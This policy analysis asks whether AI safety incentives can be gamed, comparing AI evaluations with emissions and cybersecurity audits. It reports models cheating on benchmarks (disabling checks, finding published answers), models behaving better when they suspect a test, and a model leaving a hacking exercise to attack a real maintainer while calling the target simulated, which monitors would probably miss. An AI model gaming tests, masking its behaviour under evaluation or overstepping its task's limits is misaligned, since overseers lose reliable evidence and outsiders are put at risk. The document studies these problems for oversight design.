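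The cases of cheating fall into two categories. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer. On Cybench, a hacking test, models searched the internet for published solutions. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring system without doing the task properly. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, some models disabled the checks that would have caught their mistakes.

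| Test | Category | Attempts that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

On the last test, which is also about hacking, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

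These figures come from tests of skill, not safety. Cheating on a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous, so it would not help a developer win a safety reward. But the same kind of cheating could help if the government paid for models that repair security flaws well, because those tests would use similar tools and automatic scoring.

A developer can get an inflated safety score without intending to. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks. If a training task has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit loopholes and then do the same in an official test. The developer may not know why its score rose.

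CAISI's low rates may not hold for other evaluations. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests, so the models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked their access to a website that hosted many of the test questions and answers.

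Cheating also makes comparisons unfair. If two developers' models are equally good at a task but only one exploits a loophole, the other developer could lose the reward because its model followed the spirit of the instructions.

### What the countermeasures cost

Secret prompts stop developers from training on the exact questions until the first test. After that, secrecy depends on where the model runs. On Chatbot Arena, a developer that hosts its own model can collect every prompt users send to that model. A developer could do the same during a safety test if the evaluator reached the model through the developer's servers. The evaluator could run the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to trust the evaluator with valuable weights.

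MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a model does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones, its developer may have trained it on the old set. This comparison requires a steady supply of new prompts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks of relying on private evaluators that hide parts of their process. For its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons withholds the attacks from the public but keeps the evidence available to authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

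AI systems can write new prompts more cheaply than people can. When Deniz and colleagues generated their safety test three times, the models ranked in nearly the same order each time. But two human reviewers both agreed with the original labels on only 93.5% of a sample of prompts, so a company that misses the pass mark by a point could dispute its score. New prompts could also be harder than the old ones, so a model might pass in March and fail in June without having changed. Evaluators could keep some secret prompts the same in every round to measure changes in difficulty, although a developer that recorded those prompts could train on them.

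A test that covers more languages, longer conversations and more types of harm would be harder to pass by preparing for a few topics. Gasser and colleagues recommend several separate measures instead of one overall score, because an average can hide a serious weakness. AILuminate already grades each hazard separately, and a government could require a pass in all 12. However, a model with a 98% chance of passing each category would fail at least one about 21% of the time if the results were independent. The government would therefore need to allow retests, which would give weaker models more chances to pass by luck. A broad test can also miss dangers the evaluator has not thought of, as Truong and colleagues' model showed.

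Paired tests stop a developer from earning a high score by refusing everything, but experts have to write the pairs and decide which requests a model should refuse. The tests will still miss some problems. In the protein-design study, nine of 18 leading models often answered the riskiest requests with partial help and warnings, which a simple count of refusals missed.

To limit selective submission, Singh and colleagues propose that each company test no more than three versions at a time and that the leaderboard permanently publish every score. These rules would make it riskier for developers to get early feedback on unfinished models. A developer could still test hundreds of versions privately on a practice set and submit only the one that scored best. That version would probably do worse on the official prompts if it had only been lucky, but it would probably keep its advantage if it had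 learned the style of the test.

To prevent gaming, MLCommons also bars developers from studying AILuminate's hazard categories and training a model to refuse those topics. The product they advertise must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Violations can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and developers' own declarations, so a dishonest company might escape notice.

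For agent evaluations, Hamin and Edelman suggest closing loopholes, stating which tools and methods a model may use, and reviewing transcripts. CAISI built an AI tool to search its transcripts because reading them all would take too long. People still have to judge unclear cases, such as whether looking up documentation counts as research or cheating. Blocking the internet prevents models from finding answers online, but it also makes the test less like real work. Reviewers can miss cheating they do not know to look for, and a transcript may show no cheating if the model behaves well only when it notices a test.

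## Products that behave differently under test

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose pollution controls worked fully only during official tests. As Gasser and colleagues recount, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned in 2015 that the company's engineers had written software to detect a test and change how the car ran during it. An AI developer could design a product to do the same, but a model can also learn to behave differently under test without anyone planning it.

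### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, where each car follows a fixed schedule of speeds and nobody steers. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen's software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car ran its pollution controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

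Researchers exposed this by chance while studying how well diesel cars built to strict American standards performed on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three of these cars with portable instruments on board. In 2014 the team reported that two Volkswagens had emitted 5 to 35 times the legal limit on the road, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit.

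Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In the United States, the company agreed in 2016 to settle for up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back cars and compensating owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

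### Legal tuning to the laboratory

Manufacturers could also get flattering results legally. Under Europe's old fuel-consumption test, they could choose favourable tyres, start with a full battery and run the test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range. They could then declare a figure up to 4% better than the one they measured.

The ICCT compared official ratings with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. In 2001, European cars used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. By the mid-2010s the gap was about 40%. The test left out things like air conditioning, which explains some of the gap but not why it grew fivefold. During those years European governments began setting carbon dioxide targets for manufacturers and taxing cars by their official emissions.

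In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee studied who gained and lost when carmakers gamed fuel-economy tests. A misleading rating harms buyers who choose a car because they expect it to use less fuel. But gaming the test costs a manufacturer less than building a more efficient car, and competition passes some of that saving on to buyers in lower prices. In their simulations, the lower prices usually outweighed this harm, so buyers benefited even when they believed the ratings. The public lost because it bore the damage from the extra carbon dioxide.

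This is a bad sign for any AI incentive that relies on customers to expose weak safety tests. A business that gets a cheaper model and a tax credit for buying it has little reason to complain if the model is less safe than certified, as long as most of the risk falls on other people.

### Taking the test onto the road

The European Union began requiring real-driving emissions tests for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A tester fits portable instruments to the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes on city streets, rural roads and motorways. The route and traffic vary, so software cannot detect the test simply by matching a known driving schedule.

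The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but a car could at first emit 168 on the road and still pass the road test. For models approved from 2020, regulators reduced this to about 114. In 2014, before the road test began, the ICCT found that 15 new diesel models emitted an average of seven times the laboratory limit on the road. In later measurements, diesels approved under the road test have generally emitted close to the limit or less in ordinary driving. The rules still exclude some conditions, including temperatures below −7°C, so a car can pass and still pollute much more on a very cold day.

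The road test limits nitrogen oxides and particles but not fuel use. For fuel use, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test and required new cars to carry a meter that records fuel and distance. The European Commission's first large set of readings, from cars registered in 2021, showed petrol and diesel cars using about 20% more fuel than their ratings. That is half the earlier gap, although part of the improvement comes from higher official figures rather than lower consumption. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their ratings, largely because the laboratory formula assumed owners would charge them far more often than they did.

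The gap has also begun to widen again. The ICCT found that it grew from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022 in German drivers' records, which give lower figures than the meters. The meters show this, but manufacturers' carbon dioxide targets have continued to depend on the laboratory result.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Volkswagen's engineers had to decide which cues would reveal a test, but an AI model can learn such cues from its training data, which may include public discussions of the tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It does not distort a score if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

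The simplest measure is how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can search that text for signs of suspicion. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, did this for Muse Spark. Its summary gives the rate of suspicion as 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of those from internal ones, but its detailed results give 17.6% and 1.0%.

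The lower pair matches the published data, in which 17.6% is the average of the rates on six public benchmarks. Pooling all the samples from those six instead gives about 10%, because the largest benchmark had the lowest rate. If a government ever set a limit on evaluation awareness, it would have to specify how to calculate the rate.

Whichever figure is right, Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned the possibility of being tested far more often on public benchmarks than on internal tests. Meta suggests that the model's training data may have included material about those benchmarks, or that the internal tests may have seemed more realistic. In one public coding test, the model's reasoning described the task as a "classic 'integrity test'". Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model, and Apollo's name sometimes appeared in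 Muse Spark's reasoning.

All these figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. According to cheema, Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. 43% scored 6 or higher, meaning the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. For three earlier models, the share was 32% to 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

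An evaluator can also ask a model directly, by showing it a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and measuring how well it separates them. Both kinds are needed because a model that labels everything a test would score perfectly on tests alone. Meta's scorecard lists "prompted" evaluation awareness of 42.9 for Muse Spark, 43.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.4 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model can therefore voice suspicion often without being especially good at recognising tests when asked. Meta found elsewhere in its report that Muse Spark had limited ability to tell testing from real use.

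A model can recognise or suspect a test and still get an accurate score, so researchers need to know how its behaviour changes. Meta compared samples in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion with samples from the same test in which it did not. The difference was statistically significant in three of ten evaluations, and in all three the model did better when it was suspicious. It correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions more than 80% of the time when suspicious and about 57% otherwise. When asked about missing images, it invented an answer 14% of the time when suspicious and 32% otherwise. Its rate of deception hardly differed.

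Meta cautions that these comparisons do not prove cause and effect. A crude trick question might make a model both more suspicious and more likely to answer correctly. The model was suspicious in only 8.5% of the samples about unanswerable questions, so even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the average score by about two percentage points. If the model were suspicious every time, the same effect would add about 25 points.

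A controlled experiment would give a better answer. The evaluator runs each task twice, once in its usual form and once without the test-like details, and compares the model's behaviour. If a model gave unsafe answers to 1% of the original prompts and 6% of the disguised ones, the measured effect would be five percentage points, whether or not the model ever mentioned a test. However, the evaluator has to keep both versions equally difficult and cannot be sure of having removed every cue.

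### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, showed that a model's stated judgements can be misleading. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In one run, the model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

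Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, its standard practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the first sign of trouble was unusual data leaving the institute's systems, not anything in the test results.

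During the original run, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. They replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of its work so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

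After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked just as often as before. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every run they observed. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would therefore have scored well on a benchmark question about whether the attack was acceptable. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from more than one company, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

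Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning".

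They then built 100 other simulated hacking exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it did not finish an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
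| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models had a perfect record, but it is hard to give either full credit. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but it belongs to a group of newer Anthropic models that often suspected an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, but it identified an alignment test 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at spotting the test.

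A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its safety score too low. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its tools were returning invented results, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model believes it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had targeted a real person while describing that person as simulated. If tax credit rules excused failures because the model believed it was in a simulation, developers could dispute almost any bad result.

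These findings come from hacking exercises and may not apply to other work. The researchers also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect why the models behaved as they did.

### Fraud, accident and unprompted behaviour

Gasser and colleagues point out that a developer can deliberately build a system that behaves differently under test, or a model can adapt to the test without human direction. A developer's training choices can also cause the difference by accident. All three produce the same gap between behavior in the test and in real use, so a law would need to require evidence beyond the score to determine what the company deserves.

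A company might program its product to behave differently under test, as Volkswagen did. It could do this without changing the model, for example by switching on an extra safety filter whenever a request comes from an assessor's account. Investigators could find that instruction in the company's code or in messages between its engineers. This is fraud, and repaying the tax credit would be too light a penalty, because a company that expected only to repay it would lose little by trying.

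In an accidental case, a developer trains its model on prompts that resemble a safety test, and the model learns to refuse dangerous requests only when they are written in that style. Nobody intended to deceive the government, but the product is less safe than its score suggests. The government could reasonably withdraw the credit and require a new test without treating the company as a criminal. If the company discovered the problem and kept claiming the credit, the case would be closer to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

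A model may also behave differently under test without being instructed to and without training on anything like the test. Punishing the developer for a difference it could not have predicted might only discourage it from looking for one. A law could instead require developers to check for such differences, report them and correct them before claiming the benefit again, and penalise only those that skip the check or hide the result.

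It would be difficult to tell accidental training effects from unprompted behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's conduct came from training that favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this. An official would need access to training records, and even those might not settle the matter. A model's weights do not contain a readable line of code like the one in a Volkswagen. It may be more practical to base repayment on the size of the gap and consider intent only for fines and prosecutions.

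### Checking what happens in real use

Sampling what a model does for its customers would be the closest equivalent to a fuel meter. An assessor could grade randomly chosen conversations or rerun customers' requests in a private copy of the product. Real requests are less likely than a published benchmark to look like a test.

The main limitation of random sampling is that the worst behaviour is rare. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. The assessor would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling would work well for common problems such as invented facts, but badly for the catastrophic risks that many advocates of an AI safety credit worry about.

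AI can do much of the work of reading test transcripts. After Claude models broke into real systems during some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents but missed a set of tests that also had internet access and contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

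A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each. But using AI to review AI is also risky. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A reviewer needs to check what the model did as well as its explanation.

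Anthropic was searching logs from sources such as tests and training runs. Customers' conversations would be far more sensitive, since they can include medical details, legal advice and trade secrets. A European car reports little more than fuel use and distance, and its owner can refuse to share even that. An AI company could reduce the intrusion by running the assessor's grading software on its own servers and releasing only the totals, but the assessor would then have to trust the company to supply a fair sample. If customers could opt out, those with something to hide would probably do so first.

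Unannounced tests avoid most of the privacy problem. An assessor could open ordinary accounts, pay the normal price and send its own requests at unpredictable times, much as the West Virginia team tested cars on public roads. A developer could not switch on a special filter for accounts it did not recognise as the assessor's. The assessor would also be testing the version and configuration that customers get. But companies' terms of use may forbid such tests, and their security systems may close an account that sends many dangerous requests, so a law would need to protect authorised assessors.

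A model may still detect a test that the company doesn't know about. Convincing an advanced agent that its work is real may require realistic websites, files and people, which are expensive to build. AISI's July test was connected to the open internet, which made it more realistic but put outsiders at risk. The institute's cyber tests no longer include internet access as standard. Assessors can make simulations more convincing, but they cannot ethically expose real people to harm from an untrusted model just to get a more accurate score.

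Incident records draw on everything a product does after release, so they cover harm that sampling and surprise tests would both miss. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor their products on the market and report serious incidents. But according to Gasser and colleagues, a March 2026 report from NIST found that monitoring after release was still underdeveloped and lacked settled terminology. They add that companies and models could also learn to get around a monitoring system once it becomes predictable.

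Rewarding low incident counts can also favour the wrong company. Suppose one developer investigates thoroughly and reports 20 incidents, while another with the same number of customers barely looks and reports two. The second would get the reward. Counts also rise with use, so officials would need to know how many tasks each model had performed. Incidents may also be discovered late. The fourth incident in Anthropic's records happened in January 2026, and the company identified it in August. A government that had paid a reward for a clean record that spring could have corrected the mistake only if the rules let it reopen the claim.

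## Self-reported scores and paid assessors in procurement

A government can also reward safety through its purchasing. A buyer has more control than a tax office, because it chooses the supplier, writes the contract and can keep checking the product for years. But its information about the product's safety still usually comes from the supplier or an assessor the supplier has hired. The US military has tried both self-reported scores and paid assessors for its contractors' computer security, and the results are the closest precedent for a purchasing preference tied to AI safety.

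### How a purchasing preference works

An agency can reject every bid that lacks a required safety certificate or score, or it can accept all bids and give safer products an advantage when it compares them. Federal agencies already give small firms in poor areas a similar advantage by adding 10% to some larger competitors' prices during the comparison.

Suppose an agency awards up to 70 points for price, 20 for quality and 10 for a safety certificate. The cheapest bid gets all 70 price points, and more expensive bids get proportionally fewer.

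| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million | $10.8 million |
| Price points | 70 | 64.8 |
| Quality points | 15 | 15 |
| Safety certificate | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 89.8 |

Firm B wins although it charges $800,000 more. It could have bid $11.6 million and still won, so the certificate is worth about $1.6 million to it on this one contract. If a lenient assessor would sell the certificate for $200,000, Firm B has a strong financial reason to buy it, whether or not its product is safe. Under an eligibility rule, the certificate would be worth the firm's entire profit on the contract.

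After signing, the agency can inspect the product, demand records, withhold payment or cancel the contract. If the supplier knowingly lied to get paid, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its loss. Losing bidders can also challenge an award, a check that tax credits lack because nobody loses a contract when a rival claims one. But a losing bidder rarely has the data to prove that the winner's safety score was wrong.

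### What federal buyers ask of AI sellers

The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it and to assess its likely effects. A bad safety result can therefore keep a product out of an agency. However, no federal rule appears to give a bidder extra credit for a good result, so a model that barely satisfies the agency competes on equal terms with a much safer one.

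The main new rule of 2026 is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have gone into every GSA contract for AI capabilities. A revised version followed on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes requirements on data protection, intellectual property and ethical development. Every seller must accept the clause's terms, so it does not favour a seller whose model did better on a safety test.

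Contractors objected to much of the March draft. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents them, wanted GSA to exempt incidental uses, such as AI built into ordinary office software, and opposed a ban on AI components from foreign companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version replaced the ban with a preference for language models from US-incorporated companies. It also gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA cancels a contract for cause.

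Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have certified that its AI provider complied with every part of the clause. But it deals with that provider through a standard online agreement that it cannot negotiate, so it would have had no means of checking compliance and could have signed a false certificate out of ignorance, without trying to game the rules.

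GSA's March draft gave the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA released the draft soon after the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the order followed a dispute in which the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's model for all lawful purposes. GSA removed both provisions in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

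The government had a reasonable argument, since an elected administration has a better claim than a software company to decide how public agencies work. But the March draft would have discouraged safety, because a developer that trained its model to refuse some dangerous requests would have had to remove those safeguards or lose government business.

A buyer can also choose its definition of good AI for political reasons. In July 2025, President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A later president could keep the procedure but change the definition of neutrality. If each administration could define safety for a procurement preference, developers might focus on matching the current definition. Tying the preference to a published technical standard would make this harder,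 and the military's cybersecurity rules use one.

### Contractors that graded themselves

Defence contractors often hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Their contracts require them to protect it by meeting the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. A contractor that meets all of them scores 110. It loses one, three or five points for most of those it misses, depending on their importance, and the lowest possible score is −203. For years the Defense Department mostly relied on contractors to assess themselves and, more recently, to enter their scores in a government database.

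The department had good reason to doubt contractors' self-reported scores. Its inspector general (DoD OIG) issued five audit reports between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' inconsistent implementation of the standard. The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the programme's assessors, says the Pentagon had recognised by 2020 that contractors were misreporting how far they complied.

The MORSECORP case shows how large the errors in self-reported scores could be. In January 2021, the Massachusetts contractor reported a score of 104. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company admitted these facts. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000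 of the settlement.

An outside consultant had therefore found the problem almost a year before it appeared in the government's records. The consultant reported to MORSECORP, which decided what to tell the Pentagon.

LOGZONE, a logistics firm in Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors examined its systems in February 2024 and scored it at −170. In June 2026 the firm agreed to pay $507,144, although the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that the claims are only allegations. Prosecutors pick the worst cases, so neither gap is likely to be typical.

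Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) calculates that LOGZONE paid twice the $253,572 that its settlement classed as restitution. If that multiple is typical, a contractor that expects less than a 50% chance of getting caught gains on average by lying, before counting legal fees and lost business. With full triple damages, the expected chance would have to be less than one in three.

The chance of getting caught has probably been much lower than either figure. The defence industry has more than 100,000 companies. MORSECORP's settlement in spring 2025 was only the ninth since the government announced its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest were for $11 million each. More settlements have followed, including one for $2 million described in Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell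 Settlement*.

Honest contractors can also overrate themselves. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same standard, admits that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It explains that a company's security staff have to report their own shortcomings to their bosses. An AI developer's safety team would be in the same position if a large contract depended on its report.

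### The suspension of outside assessment

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and made a current self-assessment a condition of winning many contracts. The second phase, due a year later, would have required companies with more sensitive information to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase but kept the self-assessments and some government-led checks.

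The Department of Defense halted the CMMC Phase 2 requirements mainly because of cost and a shortage of assessors. Officials said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and only about 100 firms could do them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. They put the cost to small and medium-sized businesses at more than $7 billion a year. In March, GAO had warned in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that outside factors could impede the programme, and DefenseScoop reports that GAO thought some small businesses might leave the industry.

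The Cyber AB, which depends on the programme for its existence, disputes this. It counts more than 110 assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors, and expected to have enough by the end of 2028. But assessors had certified only about 2,000 contractors since early 2025. At that pace, certifying 100,000 would take roughly 80 years. The pace was rising, and the deadline would have raised it further, but it would have had to increase many times over.

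The Small Business Administration estimates that certification costs a small firm about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it can assess itself (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The two groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that about two-thirds of the cost would remain without outside assessors. Much of the money goes to security work and the paperwork to prove it.

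Some of that paperwork does little for security. The Cyber AB says it had to run exercises solely to satisfy its assessors and write risk assessments around the keywords they expected. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon official in charge of the review, similarly complained that "compliance doesn't equal security." She wants continuous checks to replace assessments that describe a company on a single day.

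The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its review. Over half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because many came from companies that would have had to pay. In October its task force set out short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). For now the department again relies mainly on self-reported scores, the method that had failed, with lawsuits as the deterrent. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns contractors that the legal risk of an inaccurate score may even have risen.

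A survey by CyberSheath, a consulting firm that helps contractors comply, gives some idea of how reliable the scores are now. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports that the average reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, but the share of respondents who were extremely or very confident in their own score fell from 89% to 65%. Contractors may have claimed higher scores because contracts had begun to depend on them. They may also have improved their security while learning how demanding the standard is. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and a government that saw only the scores would have missed the fall in confidence.

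Outside assessment alone would not have settled the matter, because contractors choose and pay their own assessment firms. MeriTalk reports that 63% of contractors in the survey that had been through an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt, but this figure doesn't show whether the assessors were strict or lenient. A 2025 report by the DoD inspector general found that the Pentagon had no process for verifying that the Cyber AB authorised only qualified firms. Someone has to repeat the assessors' measurements to find out whether the assessors tell the truth about the companies that pay them.

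### Auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) is still the best evidence on assessors chosen and paid by the companies they check. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory picked its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it.

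The economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one, the old system continued. In the other, 233 factories got a new system with several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- A separate team returned to some factories without warning and repeated the measurements.
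- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the second team.

Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot that damages lungs. The researchers measured the share at 59%. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, much like the fuel economy of cars designed around a tax bracket, although the carmakers had actually changed their cars.

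The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly when the factory was not their customer, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest people.

Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Most of the reduction came from the factories with the worst readings, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because Gujarat's regulator saved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator was ready to act on them.

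The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment, or how much either would achieve without re-checks. Its measurements were also easier to check than AI safety tests. Two competent teams measuring dust in the same chimney should get similar results, so a large difference is a sign of dishonesty or carelessness, but teams testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour may disagree simply because they used different prompts or tools. A re-check can still catch an assessor that skipped the work or misreported the results of a fixed test, but it would be less useful against one that chose an easy test.

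### The flag outside the factory

Arbel expects prestige to be harder to game than money, and cites worksites in the US Voluntary Protection Programs, whose injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages. Besides giving these sites a flag, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts them from routine inspections, so joining reduces the chance that an inspector will find a problem.

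In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), GAO concluded that OSHA's controls did not ensure that only qualified worksites took part. Workers had died at 30 participating sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA did not require its regional offices to document their responses to the deaths, and some sites stayed in the programme although they no longer met its standards. GAO also found that OSHA had set no goals or measures for judging whether the programme worked. OSHA has tightened its procedures in the 17 years since, but the findings cover a period when the programme was growing quickly and officials were advertising its low injury rates.

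The rates come from employers' own records. An employer does not have to record an injury that needs only first aid, so it can lower its rate by limiting treatment to first aid. For another 2009 report, *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process Could Improve the Accuracy of Worker Injury and Illness Data*, GAO surveyed doctors and nurses who treat injured workers. More than a third said they had been pressured to provide insufficient treatment.

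Careless employers may also leave out more injuries than careful ones. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst et al., 2008) compared construction contractors' official injury records with medical claims from the same building project. Contractors with a poor safety climate, where workers thought management cared little about safety, had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% for those with a good safety climate.

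Suppose a careless contractor has 100 injuries and a careful one of the same size has 50. At those rates, the careless contractor records 19 and the careful one about 27. A government that awarded the contract to the company with fewer recorded injuries would choose the careless one, which had twice as many actual injuries.

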